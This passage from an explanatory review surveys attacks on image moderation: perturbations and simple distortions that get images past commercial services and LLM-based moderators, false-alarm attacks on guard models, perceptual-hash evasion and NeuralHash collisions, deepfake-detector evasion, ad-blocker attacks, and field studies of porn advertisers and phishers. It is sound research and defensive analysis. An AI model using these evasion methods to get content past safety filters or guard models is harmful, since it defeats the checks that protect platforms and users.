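| Pornography sample | 912 of 1,000 | 1.3% to 8.1% |
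| UnsafeBench (sexual content, violence and self-harm only) | 704 of 3,010 | 16.3% to 34.7% |
| Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 13.6% to 21.5% |

Simple changes worked better outside the pornography sample, perhaps because pornographic photographs score far above the threshold while many other flagged images are borderline. Alecci and colleagues do not report the scores needed to confirm this. Within UnsafeBench, decisions about self-harm changed most often and decisions about violence least often.

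The researchers interpret the memes result as evidence that simple changes disrupt a service's ability to understand text and picture together. This is doubtful because, as they note, according to OpenAI's documentation the service judges hate only in text submitted as text, and they submitted the memes as images. If the documentation is right, the service must have flagged those 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The researchers left unsupported categories out of the UnsafeBench test for this reason.

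They conclude more broadly that switching from older classifiers to services built on large general-purpose models doesn't by itself make moderation secure. The results support this, since OpenAI describes its service as built on GPT-4o and it also failed. But the results can't show whether the newer kind is more robust than the older, because Amazon and Google disclose too little about their models to tell which kind they use. Qu and colleagues compared the two kinds directly, testing five conventional classifiers and three built on vision-language models. The vision-language classifiers withstood small perturbations better, but an attacker with white-box access could still fool them.

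### Whether people can still read the image

Enough blur or noise will get any picture past a filter, because nothing recognisable remains. Alecci and colleagues therefore limited the distortion using multi-scale structural similarity, which compares the patterns of light and dark in two images at several levels of detail. Identical images score 1, and the score falls as the images diverge. For each picture and each kind of blur or noise, the researchers kept the strongest version that scored at or above a chosen threshold when compared with the original.

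Suppose five increasing strengths of blur give similarities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.61 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.6, only the fourth version counts, because it has the strongest blur that stays above the threshold. If the service flags the fourth version but would have passed the third, the attack still counts as a failure. An uploader who can try several strengths will therefore do at least as well as the reported rate.

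At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the more effective kind of noise succeeded in 30 to 46 per cent of cases across the three services. These rates are much higher than most of those for colour changes. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's service, the decision on nearly every pornographic image changed at some strength of noise. That analysis set no similarity threshold, so some of the images may have been too degraded to be worth viewing.

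A similarity of 0.6 does not guarantee that a person can recognise the content. Alecci and colleagues state that the content stays recognisable, which is clearly true of greyscale pictures, but they report no test with human viewers. The lack of such a test matters most for images with heavy noise. Their figures are best treated as the rate at which the services changed their answers, and an unknown share of those changes comes from images whose content people could no longer recognise.

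In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,700 images containing harmful text that is hard for a model to read or interpret, such as words formed by the trees in a forest scene. They generated 600 of the images and collected the rest from the web, some from communities that share such tricks. To check legibility, three people examined each image independently, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed on what the text was.

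The researchers then instructed six general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as moderators. The models passed between 84.5 and 98.6 per cent of the images as safe. They often failed to read the text, which GPT-5 transcribed correctly in only 21.6 per cent of cases. But models sometimes passed images even when they could read the text. In one group of images, where the message was legible but surrounded by innocent material, Gemini transcribed 64.2 per cent of the messages and still passed 83.7 per cent of the images.

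The check by human annotators is better evidence than a similarity score that people can read what the model misses. However, the annotators were looking for hidden text, which a person scrolling past might not notice. The study also lacks a baseline for how often the models would pass the same messages in plain type. The models passed 84.5 to 98.6 per cent of all 1,700 images, but some of these may contain messages that the models would have allowed without any disguise.

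### What optimisation adds

| Study | How the researchers altered the images | Rate counted over | Check by people | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Perturbation computed on public encoders | 100 versions of ten hand-picked pictures, all flagged originally | Researchers inspected the generators' cartoons | 100% by two filters; 70% to 100% by three generators |
| Alecci and colleagues | Fixed colour changes | Every image in a random sample that the service had flagged | None reported | 0.81% to 43.97% by three services |
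| Li, Ma and colleagues | Hidden or disguised text | All 1,700 images | At least two of three annotators could read the text | 84.5% to 98.6% by six models |

These methods can't be ranked by the last column, because the studies used different pictures and different services, and each counted success over a different kind of total. Alecci and colleagues did not test the two nudity filters that failed on every altered file, and nobody has published results for both methods on the same pictures and filter.

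Optimisation may still have made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues' ten pictures were clear violations that the filters had flagged with near certainty, so they should have been harder to disguise than a sample that includes borderline cases. The perturbations also barely changed how the pictures looked, which may matter to someone who sells or shares images, since a photographic negative or a speckled picture is a poorer product. Optimisation also let the researchers choose what the model would detect, which blur can't do.

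Simple changes to an image take almost no effort and require no knowledge of the target system. A success rate of a few per cent may be enough for someone who needs to get only one picture through and doesn't mind losing accounts. On a platform that receives millions of uploads, even a low success rate lets many pictures through if many people try.

### Earlier tests and the suppliers' responses

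In an older study, Li, Ji and colleagues compared simple and more elaborate methods on the same services. They submitted 300 pictures, 100 each of pornography, violence and politicians, to services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. Some of these services offered to detect politicians because customers wanted to block political images. Before any attack, the services caught between 54 and 95 of the 100 pornographic pictures, and the three that checked for violence caught between 30 and 67 of the violent ones.

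The researchers then altered the pictures that each service had caught. Simple processing, such as adding noise or changing the brightness, eventually defeated every service in every category. Two methods that searched for effective changes by querying the service got only 19 to 80 per cent of the pornographic pictures through, usually with no more than 1,000 queries each. However, the researchers increased the noise and brightness changes until the service missed the picture, which sometimes badly degraded it. The searches changed far fewer pixels, in the smallest alteration less than one per cent of the picture. The study therefore shows a trade-off between effort and image quality more than the superiority of either method.

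The researchers had found that ordinary JPEG compression weakened some of the attacks, so they removed this obstacle by saving every picture in a format that preserves each pixel exactly.

Two suppliers, Amazon and Google, appear in both the 2019 and the 2026 study, and both studies converted pornographic pictures to greyscale. In 2019 this got about 11 per cent of the flagged pictures past Amazon's service and 4 per cent past Google's, compared with 1.8 and 1.1 per cent in 2026. The services may have improved, but the comparison is weak evidence because the 2019 percentages rest on fewer than 100 pictures per service, and the two teams used different collections and different rules for what counted as flagged.

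The papers give little detail about how suppliers responded. Li, Ji and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and describe the acknowledgements they received as active and positive, but do not say whether any company changed its service. Zhang and colleagues notified xAI, which runs the Grok chatbot, on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months, but received no reply. Alecci and colleagues report no response from OpenAI, Amazon or Google.

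### Flooding reviewers with false alarms

A defence can also increase false alarms. When Li, Ma and colleagues trained an open model on half of their collection, the share of disguised messages it missed fell from 95.0 to 13.5 per cent, but the share of harmless images it flagged rose from 1.6 to 8.2 per cent.

An attacker can also cause false alarms. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tried this on a commercial moderation model from Clarifai, which sorted images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". They took 30 images that the model classified as safe: ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten squares of random noise. They queried the model, estimated its gradient from the scores, and perturbed all 30 images so that the model put them in each of the four unsafe categories. This took 3,000 queries on average, and the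 model's mean confidence in the wrong category was 0.7. The model rated one image safe with a confidence of 0.96 before the perturbation and explicit with a confidence of 0.9 after it.

Such an attack aims to waste the time of the people who review flagged images. If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each picture, 10,000 harmless uploads take up about 28 hours of work while real violations wait in the queue. Sehwag and colleagues add that an attacker could spread the uploads over many fake accounts. They also mention an accidental case, in which software that London's Metropolitan Police were testing to find nudity on seized devices reportedly kept flagging pictures of deserts.

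Preparing a false alarm carries less risk than preparing an evasion. Every picture the attacker submits before the attack succeeds is harmless and passes the service, so nothing marks the account as suspicious. But reviewers who see the same handwritten digit a hundred times can have the system ignore it, and the attacker then needs thousands of new queries to produce another. The researchers did not upload anything to a real platform or measure how much of reviewers' time the images would take. The experiment therefore shows that the model can be made to flag harmless images, but not that flooding reviewers with false alarms would work.

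In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms aimed at ordinary users instead of reviewers. They targeted guard models, which check what people send to a chatbot or image editor before the main model sees it. In their scenario, an attacker posts perturbed but innocent photographs online, other people download them, and the guard model then blocks those people's requests. They call this kind of threat unexplored, although Sehwag and colleagues had demonstrated a closely related one on a commercial model seven years earlier.

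The attacker doesn't know what text will accompany the picture, so Shi and colleagues moved the picture's embedding towards those of many unsafe images at once. With white-box access to four open guard models and a budget of 16 steps, they made the models reject between 76 and 86 per cent of harmless pictures sent with realistic requests. In roughly four out of five attempts, they also made a model assign an innocent photograph to a category they had chosen, such as violent crime. On a platform that reports or suspends users for serious violations, such a false label could do more harm than a blocked request.

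When Shi and colleagues tried the perturbed pictures on guard models other than the one they had used to compute the perturbations, the success rate fell to between 0.7 and 3.7 per cent. They present this as an advantage for a company that wants to sabotage a competitor without disrupting its own service. It also means that the attack, as they built it, would probably fail against a commercial service with secret weights, though they did not test one. They worked on one guard model at a time, which tends to produce perturbations that work only on that model. A more determined attacker might do better by using several models together, since Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on several public encoders this way and found that they worked on commercial models.

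## Tests on hash matching, fake-image detectors and ad blockers

Moderation services classify new pictures, while other enforcement systems only have to recognise copies of banned ones. These systems usually use perceptual hashing, which compares short codes derived from the pictures instead of the pictures themselves.

### How a perceptual hash finds copies

Average hashing, one of the simplest methods, shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey values. It then writes 1 for each value above the grid's average and 0 for the rest. Suppose the grid has only eight values, running from 0 for black to 255 for white. The average is 115 in all three rows below.

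| Picture | Grey values | Code | Bits that differ from the banned picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned picture | 200, 180, 60, 40, 210, 120, 90, 20 | 11001100 | 0 |
| Re-saved copy | 195, 178, 64, 45, 205, 112, 93, 28 | 11001000 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 150, 170, 30, 160, 190, 50, 140, 30 | 11011010 | 3 |

Re-saving lowered one value from 120 to 112, which is below the average, so one bit flipped. The system reports a match when the number of differing bits is no higher than a threshold, so it catches this copy only if the threshold is at least 1. A threshold of 3 would also catch more heavily altered copies, but it would flag the unrelated picture too.

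Of the 256 possible eight-bit codes, 9 lie within one bit of the banned picture's code, 37 within two and 93 within three. If unrelated pictures were spread evenly over the codes, a threshold of 3 would flag 36 per cent of them. Longer codes, often 64 to 256 bits, separate unrelated pictures better, but loosening the threshold still produces more false matches. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) ran 100 searches on about 1.28 million images with pHash, a common 64-bit hash. When they let 15 per cent of the bits differ, most searches returned at most one wrong picture. At 47 per cent, the median search returned 100,000.

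Even very rare errors add up on a large platform. A system that wrongly matches one innocent picture in a million would produce 1,000 false matches if it checked a billion pictures. If the billion included 100 banned pictures and the system found every one, 1,000 of its 1,100 matches would still be wrong.

### Matching a known picture and classifying a new one

A hash-matching system can only find pictures on its list, so a new banned picture gets through without any alteration, though a classifier might recognise it. To disguise a listed picture, an evader only has to alter it so that its hash is far enough from the original's and not close to any other entry's.

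The operator of a matching system has some advantages, since it can compare a reported match with the original and add altered copies to the list as it discovers them. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, point out that an attack therefore has to produce varied results, because if it always altered a picture in the same way, one new entry on the list would stop it.

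An attacker can cause a false alarm in a nudity classifier, for example, with any harmless image that it mistakes for nudity, but to cause one in a hash-matching system, the attacker needs an image whose hash matches, or nearly matches, that of a particular banned picture.

### Search engines and encrypted messages

Hao and colleagues tested four reverse image search engines, which find web pages where a given picture appears. These engines solve the same matching problem as systems that enforce rules, and people use them to check where a suspicious picture came from. The researchers couldn't see the engines' codes, so they computed perturbations against pHash on their own computer and relied on them transferring to the engines. They searched for 50 photographs of faces before and after altering them, and checked the results by hand.

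| Search engine | Originals with a correct match in the first ten results | Altered copies with a correct match in the first ten results |
|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Google | 48 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Yandex | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Bing | 17 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The paper reports a 100 per cent success rate on Bing, but Bing had found only 17 of the unaltered photographs. Among photographs that each engine had found before they were altered, the attack succeeded about 63 per cent of the time on Google and 33 per cent on Yandex, assuming that neither engine found an altered copy after missing its original.

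It is also unclear how much of this effect the perturbations caused. In a preliminary trial with five photographs, perturbations alone never pushed the correct match out of Google's first ten results. The larger test used stronger perturbations but also changed the pictures' proportions, a simple form of obfuscation that may explain part of the effect.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's devices, states that attacks on perceptual hashes are highly transferable. Hao and colleagues' laboratory results support a weaker claim. Their basic attack hid every test picture from a search based on pHash, but only 32 to 66 per cent from searches based on four other hashes. Versions designed to transfer raised this to between 64 and 90 per cent. Using all five hashes together didn't protect the search, because an attack optimised against all five at once hid every picture.

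Matching is more contentious when it involves private messages. End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from seeing the pictures it carries, so some companies and governments have proposed checking each picture on the user's device before encryption. Jain and colleagues tested five hashing algorithms that such a scheme might use. Their attacker could get the hash of any picture but didn't know how the algorithm worked, and so estimated the gradient by making small random changes to the picture, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with classifiers. In ten runs of 1,000 pictures each, the attack always succeeded against four of the algorithms and failed on only one picture against the fifth.

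Jain and colleagues call most of the alterations imperceptible, but they base this on numerical measures of similarity. At the loosest thresholds, a typical change of up to 10 per cent of the full range, or about 25 steps out of 255, was enough for most pictures. That is about three times the usual limit of 8 steps, so some of the changes may well be visible.

A looser threshold would force evaders to make larger changes, but it would also produce more false matches. Jain and colleagues estimated the daily number of false matches by assuming a list of 100,000 banned pictures and 4.5 billion pictures a day, which was WhatsApp's traffic in 2017. The table gives their estimates for four of the algorithms.

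| Algorithm | Strictest threshold tested | Middle threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ (developed by Facebook) | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

These are rough figures, based on research photographs and on thresholds that the researchers chose. A company could set a stricter threshold to get fewer false matches, but evasion would then be even easier. A longer list produces more false matches, since every entry is another chance for an innocent picture to match. PDQ's false-match rate at the strictest threshold rose from about 0.02 to 0.11 per cent when the list grew from 100,000 to 500,000 entries.

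Adding altered copies to the list wouldn't help much. When Jain and colleagues altered the same picture 50 times, the codes differed from one another by about as much as the matching threshold. Waiting for several matches before flagging a user also helped little in their model, in which offenders disguise all their banned pictures, because the disguised pictures matched the list about as often as innocent ones did.

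### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as people uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. A neural network on the phone would help turn each photograph into a 96-bit code, called a NeuralHash, and the phone would compare the code with an encrypted list based on material from child-protection organisations. Apple would take no action until an account had 30 matches. It promised, as quoted by the privacy research group Open Privacy, that this threshold would keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account to at most one in a trillion.

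Requiring 30 matches is a good safeguard against accidental errors. At a hypothetical rate of one false match in a million, an account with 10,000 photographs would average 0.01 false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would be practically zero if the errors were independent. But deliberate errors aren't independent, because an attacker who can make one matching picture can make 30.

Researchers soon showed that such pictures were possible. Schneier on Security's blog post *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (18 August 2021) reported that a version of the algorithm was already in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system, and that someone had found the first collision, meaning two different images with the same code. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*, the first deliberate collision came only hours after the code was published.

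Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) then extracted the algorithm from a Mac and tested it systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They used a list of dog photographs in place of the real one and tried to alter 10,000 unrelated images so that each matched an entry. About 90 per cent did, although some of the altered images had noticeable patches of colour. The researchers could also change the code of every image they tried with alterations that were hard to see. Some ordinary edits, which required no computation from the model, also changed many bits of the code.

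Apple replied that the published algorithm was a generic version, not the final one, and that the company had never meant to keep the algorithm secret. Once an account reached 30 matches, a second, secret hash on Apple's servers would check the pictures, and human reviewers would look at any that matched again. 9to5Mac also reports that Brad Dwyer of Roboflow, a computer-vision company, ran the first colliding pair through CLIP, a public image model, which easily distinguished the two images.

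This is a fairly strong answer to the fear that someone could be framed. The attacker would need codes from the encrypted list, and would have to fool both a hash they couldn't examine and a human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher, thought the most an attacker could do was annoy Apple's reviewers with rubbish until Apple learned to filter it out. But the reply doesn't deal with evasion, because the second check applies only to pictures that the first one flagged. The blog Educated Guesswork identified one main countermeasure, keeping NeuralHash secret, but noted that this would undercut Apple's claim that outsiders could verify the system.

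Struppek and colleagues were more worried about who controls the list. A government could add codes of political images, or spread innocent-looking pictures altered to match existing entries and see whose devices reported them. Human review offers less protection if the reviewers work for the same authority. The codes also reveal a little about the photographs. A simple network given only an image's code picked the correct category from 1,000 options in 4.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. The Struppek and Jain teams both concluded that on-device scanning based on current perceptual hashes was not ready for use.

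TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports that Apple delayed the system's launch in September 2021, after widespread criticism, and abandoned the system in December 2022. In a statement quoted by Cult of Mac, Apple argued that children can be protected "without companies combing through personal data". IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) summarises a later explanation, in which Apple cited new openings for data thieves, the risk of bulk surveillance and pressure to search other encrypted messages. These are general privacy and security concerns, so they are poor evidence that the collisions ended the plan.

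### Detectors of generated images, and watermarks

A fake-image detector classifies each picture by looking for traces that an image generator leaves behind. It has no list of originals to compare against, because a generator can produce a new face each time. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) describes attacks on a leading detector of the time. That detector had been trained on the output of one generator but could also recognise pictures from ten others, even after compression or blurring.

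They measured the detector's quality by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real photograph. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to give real photographs higher "fake" scores than it gives fakes.

| Access | What the attacker changed | AUC before | AUC after |
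|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Pixel values, by at most 1 step out of 255 | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| White-box | About 1 per cent of the picture, covered with the same visible patch every time | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| White-box | One of the generator's inputs, before it drew the picture | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Black-box | Pixel values, by at most 1 step, computed on a surrogate | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Fooling the detector took perturbations roughly a tenth as large as those needed for ImageNet networks, perhaps because it depended on very faint traces. Changing 1 per cent of the pixels by a single step was enough to make half of the fakes pass as real. Making half of the real photographs look fake required changing almost 7 per cent of the pixels.

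For the black-box attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own smaller detector. It was clearly worse than the target, with an AUC of 0.85, but perturbations computed on it still transferred to the target. However, both detectors were trained on images from the same generator, and Alecci and colleagues found that this kind of match helps an attacker. An attacker who didn't know the target's training data might do worse.

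Carlini and Farid doubt that a real forger would bother with perturbations. Resizing, cropping or recompressing a picture often lowered the detection rate by more than ten percentage points. A forger who wants a fake profile photograph can also use any face. If a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes, and each new face has an independent chance of passing, the forger needs ten attempts on average. A platform that rechecks old pictures with a better detector may eventually find the fakes, but a false post can mislead people within hours.

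The 2020 figures show that a detector with excellent accuracy on ordinary images can fail under attack, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate of detectors in 2026, which face different generators. Zhang and colleagues' tests are from 2026, but they used general-purpose models instead of specialised detectors, and the errors were genuine historical photographs flagged as fake, not missed fakes.

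Watermarking is meant to avoid the need to search for accidental traces. The generator hides a faint pattern in each picture it makes, and a detector later looks for that pattern. This is closer to matching than to classification, because the pattern is known in advance. An attacker may try to damage the pattern without spoiling the picture, or copy it onto a genuine photograph so that people dismiss the photograph as generated. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine, since the picture may come from a generator that never adds one. Carlini and Farid's results don't measure how easily an attacker can remove a watermark, because the detector they attacked looked for unintended traces. Disclosure rules that rely on both techniques therefore need separate evidence for each.

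### Ad blockers and models on the user's own machine

An ad blocker enforces its user's rule that web pages appear without advertisements. Most blockers use lists of web addresses and fragments of page code, but publishers keep changing both to get around them. Some developers therefore built blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, as a person would. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019) tested seven visual classifiers taken from such blockers or modelled on them. Three searched a page's images for the small "AdChoices" logo that marks many advertisements, three examined individual frames within the page, and one examined a screenshot of the whole page.

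The researchers tried four kinds of attack:

- **Altered labels.** An advertising network perturbs the logo so that the blocker no longer recognises it. This fooled all three classifiers that searched for the logo among the page's images.
- **Altered advertisements.** The network perturbs the advertisement itself. Changes of at most 4 steps out of 255 fooled the classifiers that examined frames.
- **Altered surroundings.** The publisher changes other parts of the page. A nearly transparent layer over the whole page hid every advertisement from the screenshot classifier.
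- **Decoys.** The publisher adds something harmless that the blocker mistakes for an advertisement. If it disappears, the publisher knows that the visitor is using a blocker. One decoy worked on 19 of 20 pages.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 100 per cent, but its detailed results include one attack at 95 per cent, in which a single pattern had to work for all of a network's advertisements on one website. The tests were also small, with pages from ten news websites and 30 advertisements in the screenshots. Some of the classifiers were weak even without an attack, including one that missed 21 of 39 unaltered advertisements.

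An attacker could also cause false alarms on other people's posts. In one demonstration, a perturbed picture posted by one Facebook user made the screenshot classifier mark a different user's ordinary post as an advertisement, so a blocker would hide it. The attack worked because the classifier used the whole page to locate each advertisement, and the attacker controlled part of the page.

Ad blocking is unusual because the attacker has a good reason to keep the change subtle. Unlike the audience for a pirated boxing match, someone using an ad blocker doesn't want to see the content. The publisher wants to show a particular advertisement without annoying the visitor, and the ad's disclosure label must remain legible to comply with the rules. Tramèr and colleagues therefore consider ad blocking a real use for the small perturbations that Gilmer and colleagues had found hard to justify.

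A publisher trying to evade the blocker also has white-box access, because the program runs in the user's browser. The publisher can install it, extract the model's weights and compute the gradient directly. It can test as many perturbations as it likes unnoticed, then put one that works on its website. The blocker has to process each page almost immediately, on an ordinary computer, without hiding too much that isn't advertising. If its developers retrain the model, the publisher can download the new version. Concealing the code would make the attack less convenient, but the publisher could still run the program and observe its outputs.

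NeuralHash was exposed in the same way, so Struppek and colleagues could extract it from a Mac. Even an attacker who can't read the model benefits from having it on the device, because failed attempts there don't put an account at risk. Jain and colleagues assumed that their attacker could compute as many codes as necessary without sending them to the server. A company could prevent this by running the check on its own servers, where it can hide the model and limit attempts, but it would then need access to the private pictures that on-device scanning is supposed to keep from it.

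## Field studies: what people who evade filters actually do

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, so the results show what is possible but not what people with something to gain choose to do. In a field study, researchers collect material that people evading filters posted for their own purposes and try to work out how the evaders made it.

### A search through four million images

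*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest study of this kind. It examines sexual advertising on two Chinese platforms that ban explicit pictures, the discussion site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. The researchers downloaded about 4.04 million images between March and August 2018. On Tieba, they repeatedly crawled the latest posts in the 63 busiest forums to catch pictures before moderators deleted them. On Weibo, they crawled the comments on popular accounts, where spammers can reach a large audience.

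An ordinary nudity detector would have been a poor search tool, because the advertisers had altered their pictures to get past exactly that. Yuan and colleagues built their tool around two things that an advertiser can't remove, which are the contact details and enough visible sexual content to attract a customer. The tool works in four steps:

1. It keeps only pictures that contain text or a QR code.
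2. It finds each person in the picture and traces their outline.
3. It runs a classifier on each person separately, so that noise or blur elsewhere in the picture has less effect on the result. The researchers trained this classifier on about 85,000 explicit pictures and 100,000 harmless ones.
4. It sends the explicit pictures to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps those that at least one detector passes.

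This left 4,353 images, or about one in 930. Each of the four detectors caught between 28.5 and 39.7 per cent of them, and 35.6 per cent got past all four. As far as the researchers could tell, the advertisers used only simple obfuscation.

| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
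| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlaid pictures | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because advertisers combined methods, and 816 images had at least three. The researchers applied five of these methods to 250 ordinary explicit pictures, at several strengths, to check that they weaken detectors. Two of the four detectors then missed many more pictures.

Most of these alterations are obvious at a glance, but that mattered little to the advertisers, because customers only needed to see what the picture was offering and read the contact details. The advertisers even disguised the contact details so that customers could still use them. A common open-source scanner couldn't read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the collection, but the scanner in WeChat, a messaging app many customers already had, could.

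### What the headline figures leave out

On a test set of 250 obfuscated advertisements and 250 other images, the tool flagged 233 images, of which 212 were obfuscated advertisements. This means that 91 per cent of its flags were correct (its precision) and that it found 85 per cent of the advertisements (its recall). Most of the 38 it missed had text that the first step failed to detect.

The 91 per cent doesn't apply to the full collection, where advertisements were far rarer than in the test. The tool wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images, or 8.4 per cent. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 of four million images, yet it reported only 4,353 images in total. Either the test images were unusually difficult or people removed many mistakes by hand.

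Any remaining mistakes would also inflate the evasion rate. If the tool mistook a photograph of an athlete for an obscene advertisement, all four detectors would rightly pass it, and the study would count it as a successful evasion. Yuan and colleagues say they inspected all their finds and describe them as confirmed, so they may have removed such cases. If 9 per cent of the finds were harmless pictures that passed every detector, the share of real advertisements that beat all four would be about 29 per cent instead of 35.6.

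A more serious limit comes from the last step, which discards any picture that all four detectors catch. Of the 4,353 images that remained, about 1,550, or 35.6 per cent, passed all four. If the advertisers had posted another 4,353 that all four caught, counting them would lower the share to 17.8 per cent, but the study leaves such pictures out. The crawler also collected only pictures that the platforms hadn't already removed. The 35.6 per cent is therefore a share of evasions that had already partly succeeded. It isn't the chance that an obfuscated picture gets through, and it isn't comparable with the attack success rates that Alecci and colleagues measured on commercial services.

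The results may also depend on the country. In a small check of Twitter, the researchers found 6 such advertisements among 80,000 images, a rate about 14 times lower than in the Chinese data. They attribute the difference to China's stricter rules, which give advertisers more reason to disguise explicit pictures.

### Accounts and campaigns

The advertisers used 3,080 accounts on Tieba and 472 on Weibo. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the Tieba accounts, so getting a picture past an image filter clearly didn't protect a Tieba account for long. On Weibo, 399 accounts were still active, but Weibo had had less time to act, because the researchers had stopped collecting from it only five days earlier, compared with six weeks for Tieba.

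Many advertisers avoided this problem by using other people's accounts. Among the accounts still active, Yuan and colleagues judged that 166 on Tieba and 211 on Weibo belonged to ordinary users the advertisers had hacked. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 1,676 hacked accounts, which doesn't match these detailed counts.) The hacked Weibo accounts had often posted nothing of their own for months or years, and now only left ads under popular posts.

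The researchers then linked images that shared contact details or the same explicit picture, and found 19 campaigns of more than ten images each. The largest had 1,325 images, posted from 1,314 accounts over three months to promote at least seven sexual apps. Of those images, 1,238 were variants of a single picture, altered with noise, blur, covering and other changes. Making many variants would also help evade a filter that looks for copies of known pictures, though the study didn't test this.

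The three largest campaigns account for 56 per cent of the 4,353 images, so the popularity of noise in the table may reflect the habits of a few groups. The study is good evidence that successful advertisers used these methods, but weaker evidence of how common each method was among advertisers.

### The search for computed perturbations

Yuan and colleagues also searched their finds for textbook adversarial examples, pictures that looked unaltered but passed all four detectors. They found none, even when they included pictures without contact details. As a control, they used Carlini and Wagner's method to compute 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's public model. All 200 passed that model, but the search tool caught 196, so it could find at least this type. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of alterations and not on gradients.

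The conclusion is reasonable, but the search could have missed two kinds of computed perturbation. A perturbation computed against one model often fails on others, so a picture made to beat the platform's own filter might not have passed all four of the researchers' detectors. The researchers also looked only at clean pictures, although almost half of the collection had visible noise. Nobody can tell by eye whether strong noise is random or computed. But random noise already worked on the detectors the researchers tested, so the advertisers had little reason to compute it.

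### Phishing pages

Phishing is a harder test of the idea that evaders don't need subtle changes. A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords, so it works only if visitors believe it is genuine, whereas a sexual advertisement doesn't have to fool its customers.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained records for July 2022 from a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to compare logos, layouts and login forms. They considered only pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted websites. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and passed 9,174 that it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others they reviewed were hard to classify because they were unfamiliar, for instance because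 a company had changed its logo.

Of the 100 pages, 25 had altered the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had cropped something and 13 had no logo. Even phishers, who need to be believed, evidently expect some visitors to overlook such flaws, and they can tolerate losing those who notice.

Like the sample of advertisements, this sample leaves out the most successful attacks. The researchers looked at pages that made the detector uncertain. If a phisher had computed a perturbation that made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page would never have reached the analysts' queue. The study can therefore show which tricks leave the detector uncertain, but not which ones fool it completely.

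The researchers' search of the AI Incident Database was even less informative. It returned a handful of keyword matches, and they said in a presentation of their paper that they had found no evidence there of real incidents caused by adversarial examples.

### Layers of defence, and a contest

Facebook's defences, described in the same paper, help explain why a platform's own image model may seldom face a computed attack. The first layer blocks automated activity, so it would stop many of the repeated queries that black-box methods require. Later layers look for stolen or fake accounts and unusual behaviour. If the earlier layers work, most violations that reach the nudity model are small in scale and come from ordinary users, who are the least likely to compute a perturbation. The system may also respond differently to the same picture at different times, which makes it hard for an attacker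 to learn from its responses.

The advertisers on Tieba and Weibo fit this description. They put much of their effort into getting accounts and varying their pictures, and a perfect perturbation would have solved neither problem.

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a contest held in 2021. The organisers gave each team ten phishing pages and seven machine-learning detectors. Teams had to change the pages' code, but not their appearance, until every detector gave every page a phishing probability below 10 per cent. The organisers ranked teams by number of successes and broke ties in favour of teams that had used fewer queries. Four teams achieved a perfect score.

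| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two specialists from the security company Kaspersky; finished on day 42, the last day |
| 2 | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners had considered building a copy of the detectors, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind, but this would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries alone leaves out the time and expertise an attack requires. The fourth team used 31 times as many queries as the winners, but its method may have taken the least time and expertise.

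The contest is weaker evidence about what real evaders prefer. Its rules rewarded using few queries, which favoured experts over automation. The detectors also returned exact probabilities, which a phisher facing a hidden system wouldn't get. The teams altered code rather than images. But the contest does show that people who understand a system can beat several detectors without computing a gradient.

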